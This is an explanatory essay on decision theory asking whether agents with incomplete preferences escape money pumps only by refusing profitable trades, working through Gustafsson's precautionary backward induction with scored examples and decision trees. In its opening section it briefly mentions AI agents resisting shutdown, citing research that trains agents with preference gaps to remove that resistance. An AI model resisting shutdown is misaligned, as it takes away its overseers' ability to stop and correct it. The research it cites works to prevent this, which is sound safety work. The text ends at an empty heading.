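# Do agents with incomplete preferences avoid money pumps only by refusing profitable trades?

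## What are preference gaps, and how does an agent that has them plan ahead?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In the standard version, expected utility theory, an agent values each option by averaging how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probability, and picks an option with the highest average. This assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

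An agent has a *preference gap* between X and Y (in symbols, X ∥ Y) when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Preferences with at least one gap are *incomplete*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one might well be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think an agent can have incomplete preferences without being at fault. On a common view, rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but does not require it to have a judgment about every pair of options.

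One argument that incomplete preferences are irrational uses a *money pump*, a series of offers through which an agent knowingly ends up paying for what it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends such arguments for completeness and for most of the other axioms behind expected utility theory. The dispute also matters to people who design AI agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work that tries to remove one source of resistance to shutdown by training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. This leaves the agents with preference gaps between histories of different lengths.

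### Telling a gap from indifference

From the outside, a preference gap looks a lot like indifference, since in both cases the agent has no preference and may choose either option. Gustafsson argues that if we relabelled every indifference of an agent with complete preferences as a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit than before, and the distinction would have no practical substance. A gap therefore has to differ from indifference in practice, and the usual test is whether it persists when one option is slightly improved.

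An agent that is indifferent between two $20 notes will prefer either one if it comes with a $1 bonus. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. Neither is better than the other for her. A seven-day holiday would be slightly better than the six-day one, but still not better than the course. If the six-day holiday and the course were exactly equal for her, the extra day would make the holiday better.

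A *sweetening* of an option X, written X+, is just like X except that it is certainly better in some way the agent cares about. A *souring*, X−, is just like X except that it is certainly worse in some such way. Adding a $1 bonus or a $1 fee is a convenient example, but the change need not involve money (Kay's extra day at the beach is also a sweetening). Indifference is sensitive to every sweetening and souring, while a preference gap is insensitive to at least some of them.

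Gustafsson derives this insensitivity from a stipulation and a substantive assumption. He stipulates that if X ∥ Y, then at least one of the two has a souring that the agent likes less than the original but that still leaves a gap with the other option. If any souring, however slight, would settle the comparison, he is willing to treat the pair as a case of indifference. He then assumes symmetry, meaning that if one option can be soured without closing the gap, so can the other. He reasons that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should make it perplexing from both directions. Together, the two steps guarantee that, for any gap X ∥ Y, there is a souring X− with X ≻ X− ∥ Y, where ≻ means "is preferred to".

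Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that reading, Kay can sign up for the painting course without having preferred it. Many economists instead take choices to show what an agent prefers, so an agent that always has to choose something has complete preferences. Behaviour alone can still give evidence of a preference gap. An agent that sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other, and keeps doing so after someone adds $1 to one of them, does not behave like an indifferent agent.

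### An agent with two evaluations

Suppose an agent is undecided between two evaluations, each of which gives every option a score for how good it is overall. The agent prefers one option to another only when the first scores higher on both evaluations. If two options have the same pair of scores, the agent is indifferent between them. If each option scores higher on one evaluation, the agent has a preference gap between them. (No options in the example tie on one score and differ on the other, so we don't need a rule for that case.) This is a simple version of a common way to represent incomplete preferences, which uses a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

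Let A score (10, 4) and B score (4, 10). Attaching a $1 fee to either option lowers both of its scores by 1, and attaching a $1 bonus raises both by 1.

| Option | Scores | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (11, 5) | preferred to A | gap |
| A | (10, 4) | same option | gap |
| A− | (9, 3) | A is preferred | gap |
| A−− | (8, 2) | A is preferred | gap |
| B+ | (5, 11) | gap | preferred to B |
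| B | (4, 10) | gap | same option |
| B− | (3, 9) | gap | B is preferred |

Readers can check an entry by comparing the two options' scores on each evaluation. A− beats B 9 to 4 on the first evaluation but loses 3 to 10 on the second, so the agent has a gap between them. A beats A− on both, 10 to 9 and 4 to 3, so the agent prefers A. The same comparison shows that every version of A in the table has a gap with every version of B.

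The gap has limits. A bonus of more than $6 on B would raise its first score above 10, and the agent would then prefer B to A. A fee of more than $6 on B would lower its second score below 4, and the agent would then prefer A. So an agent with gaps can respond to money, but a dollar isn't enough when the options differ this much in other ways.

In the table, the agent has a preference gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, but it prefers A to A−. If an agent with orderly preferences were indifferent between A and B, and between B and A−, it would also be indifferent between A and A−. Preference gaps are not transitive in this way, and money pumps exploit that.

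### Trees, plans and three ways to choose

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a *decision tree*. Each node is a point where the agent must choose, each branch leaving it is an option, and each path ends in an outcome. Here is the tree for two trade offers to an agent that starts with A.

```
node 1 -- refuse --> keep A       (10, 4)
   |
 accept: swap A for B
   |
node 2 -- refuse --> keep B       (4, 10)
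   |
 accept: swap B for A−
   |
   +---------------> end with A−  (9, 3)
```

In his book, Gustafsson makes two assumptions about every such tree. The first is that the agent knows the whole tree before it makes its first choice, because losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show irrationality. The second is that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, so a change in preferences can't explain a bad result.

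A *plan* specifies what to choose at each node that the agent can reach while following it. The tree above has three plans: keep A; swap A for B and stop; and swap A for B and then B for A−. The first plan doesn't need to specify a choice at node 2, because the agent never gets there. A plan is *available* at a node if the agent can intentionally follow it from there. Roughly, this means that the agent would make the choices the plan specifies and, at each node along the way, would intend to carry out the rest. In these arguments, all the plans in a tree are available by stipulation.

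How an agent moves through a decision tree depends on how much it considers its own later choices. A *myopic* chooser ignores them and assesses each offer as if it were the only one it would ever face. Gustafsson distinguishes this from *naive* choice, where the agent surveys all the plans and starts on one it likes without asking whether it will later abandon it. The encyclopedia treats the two as the same and illustrates them with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. His favourite plan is to sail unrestrained, hear the song and continue home. A naive Ulysses starts on that plan, but after hearing the song he never leaves the island.

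A *sophisticated* Ulysses predicts that the song will change his mind, so he rules out his favourite plan and orders the crew to tie him to the mast. The general method is *backward induction*. The agent works out what it would choose at the last node, uses that prediction to work out its choice at the node before, and continues back to the present.

Gustafsson opens his book with a story that illustrates backward induction. A dean offers a new professor three contracts. The professor prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate post at $5,500, and the associate post to the assistant post at $6,000, but he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the difference in pay is so large. His preferences form a cycle. If he is myopic and starts with the full professorship, he pays $20 to move to the assistant post, $20 more for the associate post and another $20 to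 return to the full professorship, which leaves him with his original contract and $60 less. If he uses backward induction, he foresees that taking the associate post would lead him to make the final swap too, so he pays $20 for the assistant post and stops there, with a contract he prefers to his original one.

The dean can respond by reordering the offers, along the lines of what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. He first asks for $20 to leave the professor's contract alone. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate post, and if he refuses that, a free swap to the assistant post. Working backwards, the professor sees that he would accept the last swap, since he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. That makes the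 first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. He prefers the former, so his foresight leads him to pay $20 for a contract he already had.

Last, a *resolute* chooser adopts a plan at the start and sticks to it. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind agents whose preferences don't change, so Ulysses is a poor example, because the Sirens' song changes what he wants. Critics ask what it could mean for an agent with stable preferences to choose against them in order to follow an earlier plan.

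### The single-souring money pump

Gustafsson calls the two-offer tree above the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a myopic agent with the two evaluations holds A, and a dealer offers B in exchange. The agent has a preference gap between A and B, so its preferences don't rule out accepting. Suppose it accepts, and the dealer then offers A− for B. The agent has a gap between these too. If it accepts again, it ends up with A−, having paid $1 to get back what it started with.

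The first trade changes the agent's scores on its two evaluations by −6 and +6, and the second changes them by +5 and −7. Neither trade lowers both scores, so the agent has no preference against either. Together they lower both scores by 1, which accounts for the lost dollar.

If the dealer had offered A, A− and B at once, the agent would not have taken A−, because A is better than A− on both evaluations. A− becomes an acceptable choice only at node 2, when A is no longer available. For the same reason, a naive chooser is no safer than a myopic one. It can reasonably start out planning to get B, and then find A− acceptable at node 2.

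The philosopher John Broome's discussion of Abraham, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, has the same structure but no dealer. Suppose Abraham cannot weigh obeying God by sacrificing Isaac against saving Isaac's life. He could reasonably set out for the mountain, and he could just as reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But turning back there is definitely worse than never having set out, because by then he has badly damaged his son's trust in him.

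Agents with gaps are, so far, in a better position than the professor. The dean's reordered offers make a *forcing* money pump, in which rationality requires the professor, given his preferences, to take the losing step. The single-souring pump is *non-forcing*, because rationality permits the myopic agent to take each step towards the loss but does not require it. The agent could have stopped at A or at B with equal justification. If it tossed a fair coin at every gap, it would keep A half of the time, end with B a quarter of the time, and lose the dollar in the remaining quarter. Gustafsson concedes that non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, because the dealer may end up having only swapped B for A, which may not benefit the dealer.

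Still, an agent that knows the whole tree and runs a risk of paying for A seems to be doing something wrong. A resolute agent could avoid the risk by planning to get B and then keeping it. A sophisticated agent cannot predict what it will choose at node 2, because it has a preference gap there. Under a cautious form of backward induction that Gustafsson defends, it therefore refuses the first trade and keeps A. It refuses only because a later offer is coming, even though it would be free to turn that offer down. If the dealer were offering only the first trade, the same agent could accept it.

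Critics of incomplete preferences grant that an agent with foresight avoids the loss, but they argue that it does so only by refusing a trade it would otherwise have been willing to make.

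## Why does a foresighted agent turn down the first trade?

In the single-souring pump, the agent can't use backward induction to predict its choice at node 2. It has a preference gap there between keeping B (4, 10) and swapping it for A− (9, 3), so neither choice would be irrational.

This matters because whether the agent has reason to refuse the trade at node 1 depends on what it predicts it will do afterwards. If it knew that it would keep B, accepting would amount to swapping A for B, and it doesn't prefer A to B. If it knew that it would go on to take A−, it would have reason to refuse, because it prefers A to A−.

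Gustafsson argues that accepting the first trade is irrational, even though it might lead to B and the agent doesn't prefer A to B. Taking A− at node 2 isn't irrational. So if accepting the first trade weren't irrational either, the agent could accept both trades without making an irrational choice, and end up having paid $1 for something it knew it could keep for free. Gustafsson thinks that knowingly doing this is always irrational.

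### Two precautionary rules

Gustafsson's narrower rule, *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*, covers only trees shaped like this one. It applies when all of the following hold:

- X− is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X−.
- The agent does not prefer Y to X−.
- The agent first chooses between X and moving on to a second node, where it would choose between X− and Y.
- The agent knows at the first node that it faces this tree.

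In that case, rationality requires the agent to choose X at the first node. In the running example, X is A, X− is A− and Y is B. The agent prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer B to A−, so it must keep A.

*Precautionary backward induction* applies to trees of other shapes too. A *rationally allowed outcome* of an option is any outcome of an available plan on which the agent takes that option and then makes no irrational choices. Under this rule, it is irrational to choose option X over option Y if two conditions hold:

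- The agent prefers some allowed outcome of Y to some allowed outcome of X.
- The agent does not prefer any allowed outcome of X to any allowed outcome of Y.

Accepting the first trade has two allowed outcomes, B and A−, while refusing it has only one, A. The agent prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer B to A, so accepting is irrational under the rule. Gustafsson's informal argument for the rule is that accepting has a possible downside but no possible upside, meaning no outcome that the agent prefers to A. He considers this argument slightly less conclusive than his argument for the narrower rule.

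Whether a foresighted agent turns down the first trade depends on what the dealer will offer for B at node 2. The table shows the results of precautionary backward induction for four versions of that offer.

| Second offer, in exchange for B | Allowed outcomes of accepting the first trade | Verdict on the first trade |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (11, 5) | B or A+ | must accept |
| A (10, 4) | B or A | neither choice is irrational |
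| A− (9, 3) | B or A− | must refuse |
| A with a $7 fee (3, −3) | B | neither choice is irrational |

If the dealer will offer A+, precaution is a reason to accept the first trade, because the agent might get something it prefers to A and can't end up with anything it likes less than A. In the last row, the $7 fee is large enough that the agent prefers B on both evaluations, so it can predict that it would keep B and is free to accept the first trade. Oddly, it must refuse if the fee is only $1, because it can't rule out paying it.

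Critics of backward induction often ask why an agent should trust itself to choose rationally at a node it could reach only by mistake. If accepting the first trade is irrational, node 2 is such a node. Gustafsson has a general answer for trees in which the recommended choice ends the series, as refusing does here. If the agent could reach node 2 without a mistake, it would still have every reason to trust its rationality there, and it would see that it might rationally choose either B or A−. Precaution would then make accepting the first trade irrational, which contradicts the assumption that the agent could reach node 2 without a mistake. So the argument works even if the agent trusts itself only at nodes it can reach without a mistake.

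### Why the fault lies in the first trade

Gustafsson derives Minimal Unidimensional Precaution from four principles. He starts with the claim that accepting both trades, taken as a whole, is irrational. He calls the general form of this claim the *Irrationality of Single Sourings*. If an agent prefers X to X− and knows its decision tree, it violates a requirement of rationality by passing up X, moving on to a choice between X− and Y, and then taking X−. This rules out more than paying an exploiter for what one could have kept by walking away. It also applies when there is no exploiter, as when Abraham turns back at the foot of the mountain.

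According to the next principle, *Rational Decomposition*, if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order and it makes an irrational series of choices, then at least one of those choices is irrational. Gustafsson defends this principle on the grounds that agents only ever act at particular moments. If a requirement ruled out the series but none of the choices in it, the agent would not be doing anything wrong at any moment, and the requirement could never guide it away from completing the series. If the agent should avoid the final choice because that choice completes the series, then the final choice is irrational, and the principle still holds.

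The condition about beliefs and preferences covers cases like the professor's, where each choice is rational given his preferences and the fault can lie in the cyclic preferences themselves. People who defend incomplete preferences think there is nothing wrong with the agent's gap between A and B, so they can't blame the agent's preferences. They have to find an irrational choice instead, and only two choices are candidates.

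Gustafsson's argument about the second trade relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that the rational status of a choice depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach. At node 2, the agent can reach B and A− but no longer A, so under this principle it doesn't matter that the agent turned A down. Taking A− would not be irrational for an agent that chose between B and A− without ever having held A, so by the same principle it is not irrational here.

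He also argues that once the agent holds A−, it has reason to regret the first trade, because it gave up A, which it prefers to A−. The second trade gives it no such reason, since it does not prefer B to A−.

One could still argue that the second trade is irrational by using *forward induction*, which here means reasoning from the assumption that one's own past choices were rational. The agent would reason that giving up A made sense only if it wasn't going to end up with A−, so it must keep B. Gustafsson replies that the agent has no reason at node 2 to care whether its earlier choice was rational. In a game, assuming that other players have moved rationally can help a player predict their next moves, but at node 2 the agent has nothing left to predict, because its choice ends the series.

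So the first trade is irrational for an agent that goes on to take A−. Gustafsson extends this conclusion to an agent that keeps B by using *Future-Choice Independence*, the principle that whether an agent's choices, beliefs and preferences at a given time are rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. Whether a choice is rational can still depend on what the agent *expects* to choose later, so the principle is compatible with backward induction.

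Take an agent that accepts the first trade and then keeps B, and suppose that it has done nothing irrational. If it had taken A− at node 2 instead, its beliefs and preferences up to that point would have been the same, and so still rational. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, its series of choices would have been irrational. By Rational Decomposition, one of those choices would have been irrational, and by decision-tree separability it can't have been the second. So the first choice would have been irrational. But by Future-Choice Independence, whether the first choice is irrational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards. The first choice was therefore irrational in the actual case too, contrary to the supposition.

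In 2016, Gustafsson defended a different view, that accepting the first trade was irrational if the agent went on to take A− but permissible if it kept B. On that view, an agent that accepts the first trade might be unable to know whether it is acting rationally, because that depends on what it does later. He now rejects the view because it conflicts with Future-Choice Independence.

### If each trade is permissible, why not both?

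Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argues that a money pump can exploit an agent that regards some options as "on a par", a relation that is supposed to differ from being better, worse or equally good. His central premise is that value guides choice. An agent may not choose the less valuable of two objects, but it may choose either one if they are equally valuable or on a par. If A is on a par with B, and B with A−, the agent seems free to trade A for B and then B for A−.

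Gustafsson replies that this argument implicitly assumes a myopic agent. Peterson's premise is about choosing between two objects, but at node 1 the agent is choosing between A and a later choice between B and A−, not between A and B. One can therefore accept the premise and still think the agent should refuse.

*Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) restates a related argument that Peterson made in 2015 against *prospectism*, a rule that Hare proposed for agents with incomplete preferences. Under prospectism, an agent may choose an option if there is some completion of its preferences on which no other option ranks higher. A completion is a complete ordering that keeps all the agent's preferences and fills in the gaps. An agent that starts with A+ may swap it for B, because B ranks above A+ on one completion. It may then swap B for A, because A ranks above B on a different completion. It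 then pays a small fee to swap A for A+, which leaves it where it started, minus the fee. Peterson concludes that we should reject prospectism, because a theory of rationality shouldn't permit a series of choices that the agent knows in advance will lead to a sure loss.

Kaivanto's solution is to combine the completions by voting, which produces a single ranking and so removes the preference gap. Precautionary backward induction also blocks this pump but leaves the gap in place. Suppose the fee is 50 cents. An agent holding A at the end would pay it to get A+, because A+ less 50 cents scores (10.5, 4.5) and A scores only (10, 4). Swapping B for A would therefore lead to A+ less 50 cents. The agent has a preference gap between that and B, so it could choose either. It refuses the first swap because giving up A+ could leave it with B, which it doesn't prefer to A+, or with A+ less 50 cents,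 which it likes less than A+.

Another response is to accept that each trade is permissible but deny that the whole series therefore is. Gustafsson discusses a counterexample of this kind to Rational Decomposition, which he takes from Rabinowicz's *Value relations revisited* (2012). An agent is undecided between two complete orderings. One ranks B above A above A−, and the other ranks A above A− above B. The two evaluations in the running example produce these orderings, so each trade is an improvement according to one of them, but the two trades together make things worse according to both. Rabinowicz claims that the series is irrational although neither trade is.

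As it stands, the example has the same problem as Peterson's argument. An ordering that ranks B above A supports the first trade only if the agent will end up with B. In correspondence with Gustafsson, Rabinowicz suggested repairing the example by supposing that the agent is highly but wrongly confident that it will keep B. The agent then looks ahead and still has grounds for accepting the trade. Gustafsson answers that his main argument for Rational Decomposition still applies to the repaired example, because the irrationality of the series would never guide the agent away from completing it.

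This answer supports the claim that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. But one could instead say that the mistaken agent's series wasn't irrational. On this view, the agent made two reasonable choices, though it hadn't expected to make the second. Someone who says this keeps Rational Decomposition and gives up the Irrationality of Single Sourings, at least for agents that are reasonably mistaken about what they will do later.

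### What if the agent knows it will keep B?

The agent may also correctly predict what it will choose later. Suppose it has a firm habit of never choosing an option that comes with a fee when it has a preference gap, and it is certain that it would follow this habit at node 2 and keep B. It seems strange to require this agent to take precautions against a choice it knows it won't make.

Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do at node 2, so its premises should be no less plausible when the agent is certain of what it will do there. He suspects that the objection is appealing because it resembles another, which says that an agent that is certain it will follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. If that were right, the second trade could be the irrational one, and the derivation would fail. But that claim conflicts with decision-tree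 separability, since B and A− are the same options whether or not the agent had a rule for choosing between them. Defenders of resolute choice reject separability for related reasons.

Gustafsson is right that the derivation doesn't mention the agent's expectations, but this may be a weakness. He accepts that whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent expects to do later. An agent that is certain of keeping B expects the first trade to leave it with B, and does not prefer A to B. If it unexpectedly took A−, it would be in the same position as Rabinowicz's mistaken agent. Anyone who thinks the mistaken agent did nothing irrational will think the same about this one, and so will reject the derivation's first step.

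This problem can arise even when the agent is uncertain what it will choose at node 2. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to keeping B and averages the possible results on each evaluation. Accepting the first trade then scores 9 − 5*p* on the first evaluation and 3 + 7*p* on the second. Refusing it and keeping A scores 10 and 4. Accepting is always worse on the first evaluation, but better on the second whenever *p* is greater than 1/7. So an agent that thinks it is as likely to keep B as to take A− has a preference gap between accepting and refusing.

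If a coin toss decided whether the agent got B or A− after the first trade, an agent that accepted the trade and ended up with A− would be unlucky, but few people would call it irrational. In Gustafsson's argument, the two cases differ because an agent that makes the second choice itself could follow a plan of accepting both trades, which is certain to leave it with something worse than A. With the coin, no available plan is certain to end in A−.

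The case for precaution is therefore strongest when the agent has no idea what it would do at node 2, and it weakens as the agent gains good grounds for expecting to keep B. Gustafsson's four principles do not distinguish between these cases. If the principles are correct, rationality requires the agent to refuse the first trade in all of them, even if it would in fact have kept B and never paid the dollar.

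## Does the agent lose anything it prefers by refusing?

When critics say that the agent in the single-souring pump avoids a loss only by refusing a profitable opportunity, they could mean several things:

- The agent declines a trade that it would have been willing to make if no other offer were coming.
- The agent declines an option that it prefers to what it keeps.
- The agent declines the first step of an available plan that leads to something it prefers to what it keeps.

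The agent declines a trade it would have been willing to make, but it gives up no option or plan that it prefers. The three plans in the tree lead to A, B and A−, and the agent prefers neither B nor A− to A.

An agent *forgoes a gain* when it ends with one outcome although it could have followed a plan to another that it strictly prefers. The agent that keeps A in the single-souring pump forgoes no gain, because it doesn't strictly prefer any available outcome to A. It was willing to swap A for B only in the sense that swapping wouldn't have been irrational, and it was just as willing to refuse. B scores 6 points higher than A on one evaluation and 6 points lower on the other, so a critic who counts the first difference also has to count the second.

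The word "profitable" is especially misleading when the offer includes money. Suppose the dealer adds a $1 bonus to B, so that the first trade is A for B+ (5, 11) and the second is B+ for A− (9, 3). The agent has a preference gap at both steps, so under precaution it still keeps A. It thereby turns down a dollar, but the dollar was available only with B, and the agent doesn't prefer B plus a dollar to A. If the bonus were $7, B plus the bonus would score (11, 17), and the agent would prefer it to both A and A−. The agent could then be sure of not taking A− later, so under precaution it would have to accept the first trade.

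Without a gap between A and B, the agent would have kept A if it preferred A, or swapped A for B and then kept B if it preferred B. So at least some agents with complete preferences would end up with the same option as the precautionary agent.

The agent does lose the freedom to pick B. If a dealer always followed an offer of B with an offer of A−, an agent that started with A would keep A forever, only because it started there. The agent doesn't end up with anything worse than it could have had, though this may seem arbitrary. If the agent cares about keeping both possibilities open, its ranking of the outcomes should reflect that, and the scores in the example would have to change.

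### A guarantee for short trees

Planning ahead can make an agent give up the plan it likes best, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast. In the simplest trees, however, the risk of a bad choice later can't keep an agent with preference gaps from reaching something better. The following proof is not taken from Gustafsson or any other source, so it is worth checking.

Suppose an agent in a decision tree without chance can either keep X, which ends the series, or move on and choose one outcome from a finite menu. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and the menu contains some Y that it prefers to X, then precautionary backward induction requires it to move on, and it will not end up with anything worse than X.

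1. Let Z be any outcome on the menu that the agent likes less than X. The agent prefers Y to X and X to Z, so by transitivity it prefers Y to Z. It would be irrational to choose Z from a menu that also contains Y, so Z is not a rationally allowed outcome of moving on.
2. At least one allowed outcome of moving on is better than X. If the agent prefers nothing on the menu to Y, then Y itself is one. Otherwise, pick something on the menu that it prefers to Y, then something it prefers to that, and so on. The menu is finite and transitive preferences can't go in a circle, so this process ends with an outcome that nothing else on the menu beats. By transitivity, the agent prefers that outcome to X.
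3. Keeping X has only one allowed outcome, X itself. The agent prefers some allowed outcome of moving on to X (step 2), and it doesn't prefer X to any of them (step 1). Under precautionary backward induction, this makes it irrational to keep X.

A dealer therefore can't deter the agent from a better outcome by adding bad ones to the menu. Suppose the agent holds A and the menu consists of A+ (11, 5), A− (9, 3) and B− (3, 9). A− is worse than A, but the agent has no reason to worry about choosing it, because A+ beats it on both evaluations. The agent might choose B−, but it doesn't prefer A to B−. In the single-souring pump, the agent risks choosing A− only because the alternative is B, which doesn't beat A− on both evaluations.

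The result also holds for menus that contain nothing better than X, since the agent then forgoes nothing by keeping X. Precaution allows it to move on only if none of the allowed outcomes is worse than X, and it won't choose an outcome from the menu when the menu contains a better one. So an agent that follows precautionary backward induction never forgoes a gain in any tree of this shape.

The professor with the three contracts shows why the proof needs transitivity. Suppose he has the full professorship and can either keep it or move on to a choice between the assistant and associate posts. He prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. But he predicts that he would choose the associate post, because he prefers it to the assistant post. He likes the associate post less than the full professorship, so he keeps what he has, and planning ahead has made him miss a post he prefers.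 Because his preferences are circular, he would have missed something he prefers whatever he did. Agents can have preference gaps without having circular preferences, as the agent with two evaluations does.

The proof also relies on the series ending if the agent keeps X. It doesn't cover trees in which both of the agent's first options lead to a further choice, or trees with more than two choices in a row.

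### The single-sweetening tree

The simplest tree in which an agent with gaps can forgo a gain is the single-souring pump with a bonus in place of the fee:

```
node 1 -- refuse --> keep A       (10, 4)
   |
 accept: swap A for B
   |
node 2 -- refuse --> keep B       (4, 10)
   |
 accept: swap B for A+
   |
   +---------------> end with A+  (11, 5)
```

An agent that keeps A here forgoes a gain, because it could have made both trades and ended up with A plus a dollar (A+). Some agents would still keep A, such as those that follow the *strict-improvement rule* and trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they hold. Such an agent doesn't prefer B to A, so it refuses the first trade and never gets the chance to trade for A+.

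Every trade the rule permits gives the agent something it prefers to what it had, so by transitivity the agent can never end up with anything worse than it started with. This protects it from the single-souring pump. To follow the rule, the agent also doesn't need to predict its own choices or know what the dealer will offer next.

We can think of an agent that follows this rule as a committee of two members, one for each evaluation, who can both veto any trade. In the single-sweetening tree, the first member vetoes swapping A for B, because its score would fall from 10 to 4. If the committee held B, the second member would veto swapping B for A+, because its score would fall from 10 to 5. Yet both members would be better off with A+ than with A. The committee would accept A+ immediately if the dealer offered it in exchange for A. It misses only those improvements that it has to reach through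 an option one of the members dislikes. (Whether the members could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes is a question about completing the agent's preferences.)

*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar rule, Bewley's *inertia condition*, under which a decision maker chooses an alternative to its default option if and only if it prefers that alternative to the default. In a series of trades, the effect of inertia depends on what the agent compares with its default. If the default is A and the agent compares it with the final outcome of each plan, it will choose a plan that ends in A+, because it prefers A+ to A. If it compares A only with the next option offered, it will refuse B and never reach A+.

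Precautionary backward induction instead requires the agent to accept the first trade, as shown above. The agent may still keep B at node 2, since it has a preference gap between B and A+. It then ends up with something it doesn't prefer to A, but it hasn't forgone a gain, because it prefers neither A nor A+ to B.

The table shows where an agent could end up under three different rules.

| Rule | If the second offer is A− | If the second offer is A+ |
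|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Strict-improvement rule | A | A |
| Precautionary backward induction | A | B or A+ |

The myopic agent risks both a loss (A− in the middle column) and a missed gain (A in the right-hand column). An agent following the strict-improvement rule avoids the loss but always misses the gain, because it gives the same answer to the first offer whatever the dealer will offer next. The precautionary agent avoids both, because its answer to the first offer depends on the second.

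### Would foresight help the strict-improvement agent?

Looking ahead doesn't help the strict-improvement agent get A+. Suppose it knows the whole tree and uses backward induction, while still applying the strict-improvement rule at each node. At node 2, it would hold B and refuse A+, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It can predict this at node 1, so it treats the first trade as a swap of A for B and refuses. It still ends up with A, because it always keeps what it has when it has a preference gap.

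If the agent doesn't know that the second offer is coming, missing A+ is little evidence that it is irrational. Someone who sells a house a week before the city announces a new railway station next door hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Losses caused by not knowing the tree don't count against an agent in a money-pump argument, and the same should apply to missed gains. The strict-improvement rule is at fault in the single-sweetening tree because an agent that follows it would refuse the first trade even if it knew about A+.

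The case is harder if the agent assigns probability *q* to taking A+ at node 2 and averages the results on each evaluation. Accepting the first trade then scores 4 + 7*q* on the first evaluation and 10 − 5*q* on the second, while keeping A scores 10 and 4. Accepting is always better on the second evaluation, but better on the first only if *q* is greater than 6/7. If the agent expects to toss a coin at node 2, accepting scores 7.5 on both, so the agent has a preference gap between accepting and keeping A. It could therefore keep A without going against its preferences, and it would forgo a gain by doing so.

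This agent looks ahead, so the guarantee for short trees depends on precaution as well as foresight. The example also creates a problem for the view that an agent can skip precaution in the single-souring pump if it has good grounds for expecting to keep B. If such expectations can justify accepting the first trade there, they can also justify refusing it here. An agent confident that it would keep B at node 2 could then refuse the first trade and miss A+, even though nothing would have stopped it from taking A+.

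### Which choice would the agent regret?

Some people find it intuitive that an agent left with A in the single-sweetening tree would regret not having reached A+, even if it can't compare either with B. A sensible agent would want to avoid this regret, and it could do so by filling in its preference gaps beforehand. If that were the only way, regret would be an argument against having gaps.

But an agent left with A has made only one choice, to refuse the first trade, so that must be the choice it regrets. The regret counts against rules that tell the agent to refuse, like the strict-improvement rule, and rules that permit it to refuse, like myopic choice. It doesn't count against precautionary backward induction, which requires the agent to accept. The agent has the same gap between A and B under all of these rules, so the gap can't explain why the regret counts against only some of them.

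Gustafsson makes a similar point about timing in response to the economists Loomes and Sugden, who argued in 1987 that agents can escape money pumps by not paying for an option if they would regret having turned it down when it was free. He objects that, in the single-souring pump, the agent would regret the first trade but not the second, so wanting to avoid regret gives it no reason to refuse the second.

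The agent can still use anticipated regret to choose at node 1, where it favors the same choice as precaution in both trees. If the second offer is A−, accepting the first trade might lead to regret, and refusing it can't. If the second offer is A+, refusing the first trade will certainly lead to regret, and accepting it can't.

An agent that accepts the first trade and then keeps B doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it has no reason to think that it chose wrongly. It might well feel some loss at missing A+, which scores 7 points higher than B on the first evaluation, but people often feel this way about choices they don't wish to undo. Kay might miss her children while she is on the painting course without thinking that she should have gone to the beach.

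When an agent can either keep what it has or move on to one last choice, the objection that agents refuse profitable opportunities applies to those that keep what they have whenever they face a preference gap, but not to those that plan ahead with precaution. To show that these planners also forgo gains, critics need a longer decision tree, or one in which both of the first options lead to another choice.

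## When does planning ahead make the agent miss a gain or pay a fee?

The objection succeeds once we add one more choice. The following tree does not come from Gustafsson or any other source, so it is worth checking. The agent holds A− and can either keep it or go on to two further choices.

```
node 1 -- keep A−     (9, 3)
   |
 enter
   |
node 2 -- take B      (4, 10)
   |
 continue
   |
node 3 -- take A      (10, 4)
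   |
   +----- take B−     (3, 9)
```

Working backwards:

1. At node 3, the agent has a preference gap between A and B−, so it might take either.
2. At node 2, continuing could therefore lead to A or B−. The agent prefers B to B−, and it doesn't prefer A to B. Under precautionary backward induction, it must take B.
3. At node 1, entering would lead to B. The agent has a gap between A− and B, so it may keep A−.

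If the agent keeps A−, it forgoes a gain, because it could have entered, continued and taken A, which is A− plus a dollar. The only obstacle was the choice it predicted it would make at node 2. It is equally free to enter and take B, in which case it forgoes nothing.

The guarantee for short trees fails here because the outcomes are offered in two steps. If entering led to a single menu of A, B and B−, the agent would never take B−, because it prefers B, so entering could lead only to A or B. Since the agent prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer A− to B, it would have to enter. In the longer tree, precaution makes the agent take B at node 2, so entering can't lead to A, the only outcome it prefers to A−.

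As in the single-souring pump, the problem arises because gaps are not transitive. In that pump, a myopic agent loses a dollar by acting on two gaps in turn. In this case, the agent acts on one gap, by keeping A−, and predicts how it would act on the other. Precaution stops the agent from making two such choices in a row, but it doesn't help when the agent makes one choice and only predicts the other.

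### The Precaution Money Pump

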